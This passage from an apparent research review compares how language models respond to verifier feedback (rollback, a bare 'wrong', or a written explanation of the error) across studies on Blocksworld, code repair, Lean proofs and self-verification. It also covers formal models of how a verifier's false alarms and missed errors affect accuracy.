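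To find out where the gains came from, they ran the same checks on the finished answers from the runs without the checker and flagged those the system would have interrupted. The model writes the same way in both conditions until the first correction, so the flagged answers in the two conditions should be comparable. The checker raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points among flagged answers. Among unflagged answers, where the system does nothing, the change was indistinguishable from zero, as expected.

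The overall gain is roughly the share of flagged answers multiplied by the gain on them. For Qwen3-30B, 53% of 10.2 points is 5.4, close to the measured 5.6. For Qwen3-4B, 22% of 6.0 points is 1.3. The smaller model gained less overall mainly because the checker flagged so few of its answers. More than three quarters of its answers were wrong, but most of those contained no false equation that the checker could recognize.

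A flag did not always mean the model needed help. Without the checker, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, but about 55% of all its answers contained an equation the checker would have flagged, so at least three in ten of the flagged answers were correct. In some of these, the model may have noticed the error itself or never used the faulty equation. In others, the equation may have been true under the problem's conditions, which the checker ignores.

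Among wrong answers with a detected error, 21% to 51% became correct with the intervention, depending on the model. These figures overstate the message's effect, because the models would have solved some of these problems on another attempt anyway. The gains also tended to be largest on problems that a model solved on only some attempts, where another attempt without the message also has a good chance of succeeding.

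Elimelech and colleagues tested only two conditions, with the checker and without it. They did not test deleting the wrong line without comment, or putting a bare "Wait, that is wrong" in the same place. So the improvement could come from the two values, the location, or simply making the model stop and look again. Because the message arrives so soon after the error, its position alone may account for much of the improvement.

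### Replaying a trace with and without the message

Bhat and colleagues measured the immediate effect of a message by replaying saved Qwen3-30B traces from their maze questions and from SpatialMap, their questions about the layout of a town. They cut each trace at a block of verifier feedback and added the opening of an answer box, so the model had to choose an option at once. They recorded the probability of the correct option with and without the feedback.

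On average, the feedback raised this probability by 32.6 percentage points on the maze questions and 7.9 on SpatialMap. The first message had the largest effect on the maze questions, where the probability rose from 0.40 to 0.88 across 281 traces. Only 78 of those traces received a second message. Later messages added much less, which Bhat and colleagues attribute to the probability already being high.

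The two versions of each trace differ only in the message, so the message must have caused the change. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of separate runs, which can also differ because of random sampling. But the control has no message, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the message the model needed.

Ruling out an option could alone produce a large rise. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40, one wrong option 0.50 and the other two 0.10 together. If the feedback only rules out the 0.50 option, and the model redistributes that probability in proportion among the rest, the correct option rises to 0.80. At least one of the maze messages works partly in this way. It states that the model's answer is incorrect, then explains that the question is about general compass direction, not neighbouring squares. The template appears to include the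 model's yes or no, and if those are the only possible answers, rejecting one reveals the other.

The test also gives the model no chance to reason about the message. In a normal run, it would keep reasoning and might use the feedback better or end up rejecting it. The size of the jump in probability is also a poor guide to the final benefit. With the whole interwhen system, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 97.7% on the maze questions and from 74.7% to 84.7% on SpatialMap. These gains are similar, although the jump was four times as large on the maze questions. Accuracy covers every question, including those that never received a message, so the two measures needn't agree.

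Replaying the saved traces with only "that is wrong" in place of the full message would take little extra work and would show how much of the rise from 0.40 to 0.88 depends on the explanation.

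## Does an explanation help more than a bare "wrong"?

An explanation often helps more than a bare "wrong" when the failed attempt stays in the model's context, but asking again from scratch frequently works as well as either. Most of the evidence comes from systems that reject whole answers or whole proofs. Very few experiments compare kinds of feedback on a single rejected step.

### What a bare "wrong" tells the model

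A bare "wrong" can lead the model to abandon a path it might otherwise have continued. It also rules out one attempt, which helps a lot when there are few alternatives but hardly at all when there are many.

On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random but never repeats a rejected option finds the right answer within two attempts 50% of the time and within four attempts every time. If it can repeat rejected options, it succeeds within four attempts only 68% of the time. In the Game of 24, a player can write up to 7,680 expressions with four different numbers (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), so ruling out one barely narrows the search.

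Multiple-choice tests therefore make a bare "wrong" look more useful than it would be on open problems, which is partly why Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) avoided them in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. Models don't always take advantage of the format, though. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Feedback Friction* that models often kept returning to the same one or two options after feedback had rejected them.

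### GPT-4 with an exact verifier

The early comparisons used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested it on Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. A program checked each plan exactly, and the model had up to 15 attempts. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when the program said only that a plan was invalid. It solved 43 when the message described the first error, and the same number when the message listed every error. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the detail made little difference, but a gap of six problems in 50 is too small to settle the question.

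Stechly and colleagues, from the same group, then used 100 problems in each of four domains. One was graph colouring, in which the model assigns colours to points so that no two connected points match. Another was Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with disguised names for the actions and conditions. In every feedback condition, the prompt contained all the earlier attempts and the verifier's responses. For comparison, they asked the original question repeatedly without this history, up to 15 or 25 times, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer.

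| Domain | One attempt | Only "wrong" | First error | All errors | 15 fresh samples | 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues saw "very little difference" between the three kinds of feedback and attributed most of the improvement to having enough guesses and an exact verifier. This is fair for three of the domains, where the kinds of feedback differ by at most four points, which could easily be chance with 100 problems.

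That interpretation fits Blocksworld poorly, because describing the first error there scored 27 points higher than a bare "wrong", far more than chance would explain, and 15 points higher than 25 fresh samples. The bare "wrong" did no better than fresh samples.

The content of the messages may explain the contrast. In the Game of 24, the message gave the value of the failed expression, such as 12 instead of 24, which a model can often work out without being told. In Blocksworld, it identified the first impossible action and the condition that made it impossible, so the model could locate its error about the state of the blocks. The messages in Mystery Blocksworld contained the same kind of information but didn't help, apparently because the model couldn't use it.

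All these messages were about whole plans, so a model told only "wrong" had to find the bad action itself. Some of the 27 points probably came from telling the model where the error was, which a verifier that checks each step does anyway.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Jiang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, tested how much models gain from near-ideal feedback. They used five solver models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, factual questions, multiple-choice science and long multiplication. After each wrong answer, the solver received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Its prompt included all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

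The feedback came at three levels:

| Level | Who writes the feedback | What the writer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | A fixed sentence, "The answer is wrong!" | Nothing beyond the verdict |
| Self-generated | The solver | The correct answer and, where one exists, a worked solution |
| Strong-model | GPT-4.1 mini | The same material |

A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

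To save money, Jiang and colleagues compared the feedback levels only on the three Llama models. On the 2024 AIME, strong-model feedback beat the binary signal by 26.7 points for Llama 3.3, 33.3 for Scout and 26.7 for Maverick. The AIME has only 30 problems, so 26.7 points is eight problems. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, the gains were 6.6, 13.1 and 10.6 points.

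The smaller gains on GPQA are expected because the test is multiple-choice. Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA with strong-model feedback, which implies about 86% with the binary signal. The corresponding figures on the AIME were 73.3% and about 47%. Accuracy on GPQA was already high with a bare "wrong", so an explanation had little room to improve it.

Most verifiers couldn't produce gains like these. The feedback model had the correct answer, plus a complete solution for AIME and GPQA, and was told to explain how to reach the answer without revealing it. The filter left the intermediate steps in place. Anyone who can run a verifier like this already has the answer, so the experiment measures how much feedback helps when it comes from a model that has the answer. Feedback from a compiler or a constraint solver would probably help less.

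Even with this help, the models fell short of the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated they would reach if they made full use of the feedback. The best models stayed 15–25% below this target on the AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. No model exceeded 20% accuracy on a task that applied the rules of hexadecimal multiplication to ordinary decimal numbers.

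The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude still failed after ten rounds. On the four tasks they report, o4-mini attributed 63–100% of the failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver didn't apply it correctly, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. Some of these percentages may describe very few problems. For example, the 85.7% and 14.3% reported for one model on GPQA would match a split of six and one out of seven questions. The term "resistance" is also somewhat misleading, because the definition seems to include a model that tries to follow the advice but makes a new mistake.

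Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause and report that they ruled out several candidates:

- Overconfidence: the average probability of the tokens in a model's first answer didn't predict how much it later improved.
- Familiarity: on factual questions, there was no consistent relationship with how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages.
- Complexity: problems that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
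- Unusually hard questions: different models got stuck on different questions.

These are correlations, so "ruled out" is a little strong. Average token probability, for instance, is only a rough measure of confidence.

The list also leaves out the wrong answers that accumulate in the prompt over the rounds. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong solutions can lower accuracy even when they are labelled as wrong. One remedy that Jiang and colleagues tried is consistent with this explanation. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round barely helped, but accuracy improved when the system also generated 25 answers and discarded any the model had already given. That filter prevents the repeated answers that a bare "wrong" only discourages. Accuracy still fell short of the target.

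### More information or more attempts?

A system that gives feedback usually also allows another attempt. If it is compared with a system that allows only one attempt, any benefit of the extra attempts will look like a benefit of the feedback.

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* reports that correct proofs rose from 56.4% without feedback to 79.7% with it. Without feedback, each model wrote one proof. With feedback, it could correct the format up to three times, try to prove claims it had first assumed, and revise the whole proof twice, and the best version counted. No condition allowed the same retries without diagnostics, so the extra attempts may explain some of the rise.

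Retries alone could account for much of the rise. Of the 436 first proofs that the checker rejected, 170 couldn't be parsed, and a second try might have fixed many of those. If attempts were independent, three attempts would raise GLM-5.3 from 53% to 90% and GPT-6 Luna from 40.5% to 79%. With feedback, they reached 79.5% and 73.5%. Real retries usually help less than independent ones would, so the diagnostics may still have helped, but these results don't show that they did.

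Opus 5.5's gain is harder to attribute to repeated attempts alone. It rose from 54.5% to 97.5%, above the 91% expected from three independent attempts. However, 58 of its 200 first responses were malformed, and extra format corrections gave it more than three chances to fix those responses.

The counts also imply that the feedback workflow spoiled some good proofs. It recovered 303 of the 436 rejected proofs, which should have brought the total to 867 out of 1,000, but the total was 797. About 70 proofs that were correct at first must have ended up rejected. The likely cause is the stage where models replace assumptions with their own proofs, which the paper acknowledges can introduce errors.

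Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, shows that comparing feedback with a single attempt can be misleading. A code model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of a set of Python tasks at the first attempt. It solved 68.8% with up to eight retries when each retry included the failed program and the test results, but 74.9% when Verma repeated the original request up to eight times. The feedback therefore made the retries less effective, although comparison with the first attempt alone would suggest that it added 12 points.

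### Taking away the error message

Verma compared four kinds of retry on 378 tasks to isolate the effect of the explanation. The table shows the share of tasks solved within eight retries. The test output is a failing input, the expected result and the actual result.

| Model size | Fresh attempt | Failed program and "incorrect" | Failed program and test output | The same, with a written self-diagnosis |
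|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Adding the test output to a bare "incorrect" improved results by 0 to 2.6 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Verma thinks the models were anchored to their failed programs. When the models could see the failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts.

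In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) did find that real test results helped models of a similar size. The experiment used only hard cases, 290 combinations of task and model where eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each condition allowed four new attempts. The models solved 8 cases when they saw only the failed program, 11 when they also saw generic bullet points, and 26 when the bullet points contained facts from running the program. Fresh attempts also solved 26. The advantage of real facts over generic bullet points is not very secure, because it reversed in a small separate sample. Still, in both experiments, test results did not clearly outperform a fresh attempt.

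Larger models may use test results better, but for them too the advantage over a minimal message can be small. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication that included GPT-4o, found the highest repair rate, 66.6%, with test results. What it calls simple feedback remained competitive and was slightly ahead on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

The most detailed comparison uses Lean proofs. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) took one failed proof for each of a set of hard theorems and varied what the model saw before trying again. They sampled four new proofs in each condition and counted a theorem as solved if Lean accepted any of them. All the prompts below asked for a correct, complete proof.

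| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 theorems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and compiler error | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and compiler error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and an error from another theorem | 27 | 12 |

When Qwen was shown the failed proof, it solved 40 theorems with an error message explaining the failure and 18 with only a notice that the proof had failed. The correct message also worked better than one of similar type and length from another theorem, so the model was using the message's content. But 40 is no better than the 45 it solved with no feedback, so the message mostly undid the harm of showing the failed proof.

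Much of this effect also comes from fixing outdated syntax. Fifty of Qwen's failed proofs used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language that the verifier rejects. On those theorems, adding the compiler error raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the number rose only from 10 to 15, which could be chance. A sentence in the original prompt specifying the version might have achieved a good part of the gain.

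DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the error messages. Li and Li suggest that it may be unable to produce the current names of library functions, in which case a message that an old name no longer exists would be little help.

Qwen also solved fewer theorems, 33 instead of 45, when the prompt included a failure notice but not the failed proof. DeepSeek-Prover was unaffected. This is some evidence against deleting a failed attempt while still telling the model about the failure.

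Qwen showed the same pattern over longer sequences. On 11 hard theorems with up to 64 attempts, it succeeded in 23% of runs when the prompt accumulated failed proofs, 45% when it also accumulated the compiler errors, and 63% when each attempt started afresh. With so few theorems, the gap between 45% and 63% could be chance, but adding errors to the failed proofs clearly helped. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 25% of runs when the prompt included failed proofs, with or without the errors, and in 75% when each attempt started afresh.

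Both models wrote their proofs without a long reasoning trace first, since Li and Li had turned off Qwen's thinking mode. A model that reasons about the error before rewriting the proof might benefit more from an explanation.

### When an unrelated explanation works just as well

Even when a message clearly works better than a fresh attempt, the model may not be using the message's information about the failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. After a failure, the system reset the scene, classified the failure and added short, standard advice to the prompt, such as grasping the object before lifting it. The model didn't see its failed program.

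Within five retries, the model recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures with the advice and 68.3% without it. But it did just as well, at 86.1%, with advice for a different kind of failure, or with the same fixed advice after every failure. The messages seem to have worked as general instructions for the task, so there was little reason to wait for a failure before giving them. When Aphale and Singh used the fixed prompt from the start, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, although that prompt also changed the wording of the request.

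General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. One task required the robot to hold a nut by its rim, but the standard advice was to grasp objects at the centre. Recovery fell from 97.5% without advice to 82.5% with it.

### Explanations for rejected steps

*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on individual steps. A Lean proof consists of single steps called tactics, and Lean accepts or rejects each one as the search proceeds. A small model proposed several tactics at each point. The system either dropped the rejected ones or passed each to a repair model, along with the proof state and Lean's error message.

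On 1,990 theorems, with eight proposals at each point, one round of repair raised the share solved from 34.8% to 38.7%. Repair takes extra time, so Deng and colleagues also compared results with and without repair using the same time per theorem. The gain was then 0.6 percentage points at 100 seconds and 2.8 at 600 seconds.

Repair turned only 6.2% of the rejected tactics into ones that Lean accepted, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of error. It was 14.6% for tactics that had made no progress, but 1.8% for type mismatches, where an expression has the wrong type for its position. Deng and colleagues think a small edit can fix the shallow errors, while the others need a different approach to the proof. Even a precise error message is of limited use if the step itself was a bad idea.

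This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the error message either. The repair model is larger than the one that proposes tactics, and its developers trained it specifically to fix Lean errors, so the gain may come from using a better model. Deng and colleagues didn't test the repair model without the error message, which would have been equivalent to a bare "wrong".

No published experiment appears to compare rollback, a bare "wrong" and an explanation on the same rejected steps, with the same model and the same number of attempts. The results for whole answers may not carry over exactly to single steps, because feedback on a step comes right after the error and leaves much less faulty text in the model's context. Both kinds of feedback might therefore do better against a fresh attempt than they do for whole answers.

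## How do the verifier's mistakes change the choice?

Plan checkers, lists of known answers and Lean rarely reject correct work, so experiments that use them show little about false alarms. A less reliable verifier will sometimes reject a correct step. After a pure rollback, the model only has to repeat the step it got right, but after a textual correction it may follow the feedback and change that step.

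### Verdict, location and explanation

A rejection contains up to three claims: the verdict that something is wrong, the location of the error, and an explanation of the error. Any of them can be false while the others are true. A binary signal passes on only the verdict, and pure rollback uses the verdict and the location. Textual feedback often passes on all three, so a faulty verifier has more ways to mislead the model.

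A language-model verifier can get one of these claims right and another wrong. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check proposed solutions. On Game of 24 expressions that were all correct, GPT-4 calculated a value of 24 for 81.6% but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and rejected the expression anyway. In graph colouring, its critiques referred to connections that weren't in the graph and often missed the real conflict. A bare "wrong" would have kept the invented connections out of the context for the next attempt.

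When the verifier is a program, the explanation usually comes from the same calculation as the verdict, and both depend on the state that the system extracts from the trace. Bhat and colleagues found that interwhen extracted 5 of about 12,000 maze states incorrectly and missed another 15. They found no errors in 14,587 tool calls, which a program reads directly. If a value is missing, the verifier abstains and the model continues, so at worst an error goes undetected. A wrong value can cause either a missed error or a false alarm with a false explanation. Bhat and colleagues caution that extraction may be less reliable in other domains.

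### A two-state model

To work out when a verifier's mistakes matter, Bhat and colleagues treat a trace as either correct or wrong after each step. Six probabilities determine how it moves between these states.

| Quantity | Probability that |
|---|---|
| Error rate, δ | a correct trace becomes wrong at the next step, without intervention |
| Unaided recovery, γ | a wrong trace becomes correct at the next step, without intervention |
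| Detection rate, β | the verifier rejects a wrong trace |
| β′ | the verifier leaves a correct trace alone |
| Fix rate | a wrong trace is correct after an intervention |
| Preservation rate | a correct trace is still correct after an intervention |

A correct trace either escapes rejection and runs the usual risk of a new error, or suffers a false alarm and depends on the preservation rate. It therefore stays correct with probability

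a = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′) × preservation rate.

A wrong trace becomes correct either because the verifier catches it and the intervention works, or because the verifier misses it and the model recovers anyway:

b = β × fix rate + (1 − β)γ.

The first theorem shows that, for very long traces, intervening does at least as well as leaving the model alone exactly when b/(1 − a) is at least γ/δ. Each ratio compares how readily a trace goes from wrong to correct with how readily it goes from correct to wrong, the first with intervention and the second without. If the model never recovers unaided, its trace eventually goes wrong and stays wrong, so intervening can't do worse in the long run.

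That conclusion doesn't hold for short traces. Suppose δ is 0.1, γ is 0, the verifier leaves 80% of correct traces alone and the preservation rate is 0.5. After one step, the trace is correct 90% of the time without intervention and 82% with it.

The second theorem covers traces of any length and needs stronger conditions. A correct trace must be at least as likely to stay correct as a wrong one is to recover, and the fix rate must be at least γ. Either the verifier must never raise false alarms or the preservation rate must be at least 1 − δ. Under these conditions, intervening never lowers the probability that the trace is correct, because each step is at least as likely to preserve a correct trace, and to repair a wrong one, as it would be without intervention.

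Pure rollback meets the condition on preservation almost by definition. If the rejected step and the text before it were correct, a redraw is correct with probability 1 − δ, the same as any other step. In this model, false alarms make pure rollback wasteful but not harmful. Textual feedback lacks this protection. Where false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues suggest mild wording such as "consider this suggestion if appropriate". They don't test this, and wording that lets a model ignore a false alarm may also lead it to ignore a real error.

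The paper tests the model against data from 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, using two rules that a program can fully check from the logs. It estimates δ at 0.45 and γ at 0. On these rules, the verifier made no mistakes and every intervention worked, so β, β′ and the fix rate were all 1. With these values, the theorem predicts that intervening can't reduce compliance with the rules, and compliance rose from 0.62 to 1.00.

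The predicted amounts fit less well. In the long run, the model predicts a compliance of 0 without intervention and about 0.69 with it. Bhat and colleagues note that these values apply to endless traces, and claim agreement only on the direction of the change. But short traces don't explain the whole gap, because the same formulas give 0.55 after one step and 0.75 after two, and never return to 1.00. A likely reason is that interwhen blocks a forbidden tool call before it runs, whereas in the model every violation counts as a wrong state until the next step. The check also doesn't test the preservation rate, because the verifier raised no false alarms.

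### A rule for choosing between text and rollback

Bhat and colleagues use their model to compare intervening with not intervening, but it also works for comparing two interventions. The rule below is an illustration, not a published result, and the example's numbers are invented.

Let P be the precision of a rejection, the share of rejections that are right. After a rejection, an intervention leaves the trace correct with probability P × fix rate + (1 − P) × preservation rate. Textual feedback therefore beats rollback when

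P × (text's gain in fix rate) > (1 − P) × (text's loss in preservation rate).

Rollback's preservation rate is 1 − δ, as before. Its fix rate depends on where the system cuts the trace. The kept prefix is clean with probability c, in which case a redraw succeeds with probability 1 − δ. If an error remains in the prefix, the trace recovers only with probability γ. Rollback's fix rate is therefore c(1 − δ) + (1 − c)γ.

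Suppose 90% of steps are correct, δ and γ are both 0.1, and c is 0.5. Rollback then has a fix rate of 0.5 and a preservation rate of 0.9. Suppose also that textual feedback has a fix rate and a preservation rate of 0.7. The table compares two verifiers that each catch 80% of wrong steps and differ only in how often they raise false alarms.

| | Rejects 5% of correct steps | Rejects 20% of correct steps |
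|---|---|---|
| Precision of a rejection | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Trace correct after textual feedback | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Trace correct after rollback | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Trace correct if the system ignores the rejection | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Textual feedback works better with the first verifier, while rollback works better with the second. False alarms have a large effect because correct steps are nine times as common as wrong ones. If 80% of steps were correct instead of 90%, the second verifier's precision would be 0.5 and the two interventions would work equally well.

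Better localization favours rollback. If more than 75% of prefixes were clean, rollback's fix rate would exceed textual feedback's 0.7, and rollback would be the better choice at any precision. Textual feedback does worse than ignoring the rejection when precision falls below 0.25, which could happen with a real verifier. The trained scorer in Gupta and Joshi's review that rejected 39.2% of correct answers would have a precision of about 0.22 if its error rates were the same on these steps.

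The rule assumes that the model and the verifier have no memory, that all steps are equally difficult and that both interventions require the same resources. The first assumption is the most doubtful. A verifier that rejects a correct step will often reject the same step again after a redraw, so repeated rollback can push the model towards a wrong step that the verifier accepts. If false alarms also cluster on difficult steps, the model is less likely to get those steps right again, and rollback preserves less than the rule assumes.

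### Rolling back to the wrong place

An early experiment measured the effect of rolling back to the wrong step. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words. Human annotators marked the first error in each trace for four of the tasks, and a mostly automatic procedure marked it for the fifth. The system cut the trace just before the error, drew up to eight replacements for that step to find one that differed from the original, and had the model finish from there. For comparison, it also cut traces at random places.

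| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
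| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Cutting the trace at the error's true location fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as cutting at a random location. It also broke some right answers, because a trace can contain a real error and still reach the right answer. The figures for broken answers are rough, since most tasks had only 45 right answers, so a loss of 6.7% on one of them is three traces.

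Tyen and colleagues then simulated imperfect locators by replacing some of the true locations with wrong ones. On most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers fixed exceeded the percentage of right answers broken once the locator was right about 60–70% of the time. Rollback starts to raise overall accuracy at that point only if half the answers are right to begin with, because only then do the two percentages carry equal weight. Tyen and colleagues point out that, even with true locations, rollback on the shuffled-objects task would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. With true locations, rollback on that task breaks even at an initial accuracy of about 87%.

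None of the locators tested reached 60–70% overall. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%, and a small classifier trained for the purpose reached at most 38% on any task. Prompts that asked for a separate judgement of each step also produced more false alarms on error-free traces than a single question about the whole trace. Each extra judgement is another chance to report an error. If a verifier accepts each correct step 95% of the time, a correct trace of 20 steps has only a 36% chance of passing.

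### When a model checks its own work

A model that checks its own work can be a very poor verifier. Stechly and colleagues let GPT-4 judge and criticize its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. They also measured its error rates as a verifier on a larger set of proposed solutions.

| Task | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy with self-checking |
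|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 16% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 40% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% |

When GPT-4 verified graph colourings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. It judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly only because most were wrong and it rejected nearly everything. Just 5 of the 30 colourings it accepted were correct, a smaller share than among those it rejected. With this verifier, the system discarded most of its correct answers and usually ended with a later, worse answer.

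Newer models check themselves better. Samanta and colleagues had the eight models from their Thought-ICS experiments judge their own first answers. Across the models, the check flagged 55% of wrong answers and accepted 89% of right ones. About half the first answers were right, so roughly 83% of the rejections were correct. But if a check with the same error rates judged single steps, and 90% of those steps were right, only about 36% of its rejections would be correct.

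The check can improve if the model doesn't reread its own solution. In one variant, the model wrote questions about the facts and calculations in the solution, answered them without seeing it, and then compared the results. This raised the share of wrong answers flagged from 55% to 59%, without rejecting more right ones. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 14B went from flagging 21% of its wrong answers to 52%, but it also rejected 10% of its right ones, up from 3%.

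With self-checking instead of the exact check, rollback corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of initially right ones. If those rates held at every level of initial accuracy, the procedure would raise accuracy for models that start below about 73% and lower it for those that start above.

The models also became worse at recognizing right answers in later rounds. Part of this decline is probably a selection effect, because an answer leaves the loop as soon as the model accepts it, and the right answers that remain are those the model tends to misjudge. Samanta and colleagues see self-verification as the main obstacle to a fully automatic version of their system.

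### What retries let through

Missed errors limit what a system can gain from retrying, however many attempts it makes. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and a share m of the wrong ones. If the system retries until the verifier accepts, the accepted attempt is correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)m). If p is 2% and m is 10%, only 17% of accepted attempts are correct. With the same verifier and a p of 50%, 91% are correct.

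This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something but don't make an accepted answer more reliable. In the 2% example, a system that stops after 5 attempts returns a right answer 8% of the time, a wrong one 39% of the time and nothing otherwise. With 50 attempts, it returns a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 83%.

An explanation that helps the model can therefore raise the share of accepted answers that are right, which extra redraws can't do. If feedback raised the success rate of each attempt from 2% to 20%, that share would rise from 17% to 71%. This assumes that the feedback doesn't also help the model produce errors that the verifier misses.

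Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this limit in code generation (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). They used the standard unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to decide which programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For some weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models couldn't have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

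Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program that passes the tests does harm. They gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed, and ignored the cost of computation. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and it could be zero for a weak model when the penalty was high. Later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

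The models in that study are old, and most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues stress that better tests would raise the limit. There would still be a limit, though, if the verifier missed any errors.

When a system checks every step, small miss rates add up. Suppose 90% of steps are correct, the verifier catches 80% of wrong ones, and the system redraws each rejected step until the verifier accepts one. About 98% of accepted steps are then correct. A ten-step trace is error-free 80% of the time, compared with 35% without a verifier, but a fifty-step trace is error-free only 33% of the time.

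### Backtracking at random

Some verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, and the score can be slightly wrong at every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that these small errors can also build up, and that random backtracking can prevent this. The verifier in the paper estimates the value of an unfinished text. When a finished answer is either acceptable or not, the value is the probability that the model will reach an acceptable answer from that text, which Xiong and colleagues call recoverability.

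A simple way to use the scores is to move only forward. The system chooses each next step with a probability proportional to the model's own probability for it times the estimated value of the resulting text. If the values are exact, this produces acceptable answers in the same proportions as the model would on its own.

Small errors can upset these proportions. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes random strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, and only strings without a *c* are acceptable. Suppose the verifier overrates by 10% every text that ends in *a*. The system then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, that produces about 5,238 *a*'s, whereas correct sampling would almost always produce between 4,850 and 5,150. Every string is still acceptable, but the system hardly ever produces one with a typical number of *a*'s.

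In a second example, the verifier's score is one step late, so it can't help the system choose the current step, and the forward method does no better than the unguided model. But the score does show whether the previous step was bad, which is useful to a system that can go back.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, allows the system to go back at any point. At each move, the system stays where it is with probability one half, a technical device that the proof needs. Otherwise it deletes the last step or adds a new one, with these weights:

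- Deleting the last step: the estimated value of the current text.
- Adding a particular step: the model's probability for that step times the estimated value of the text with the step added.

Suppose the current text has a score of 0.6, and the model has two equally likely next steps that would lead to scores of 0.2 and 0.4. The weights are 0.6 for going back, 0.1 for the first step and 0.2 for the second, so when the system moves, it goes back two thirds of the time. The low scores of the next texts suggest that 0.6 was too high. With exact scores, the next texts would average 0.6 and the system would go back half the time.

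Going back this often makes the verifier's errors cancel. If the verifier overrates an unfinished text, the weight for entering that text and the weight for backing out of it rise by the same factor. The error changes how much time the system spends on unfinished text, but in the long run it doesn't change the proportions of the finished answers.

The main theorem assumes an exact check of finished answers and scores that are never off by more than a fixed factor. After enough moves, the finished answers appear in almost exactly the right proportions. The number of moves needed grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Runs often end on unfinished text and have to be repeated, which raises the total to about the cube of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a simple change that reduces the total to roughly the square of the length. If the system instead redraws whole answers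 until one passes, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with length.

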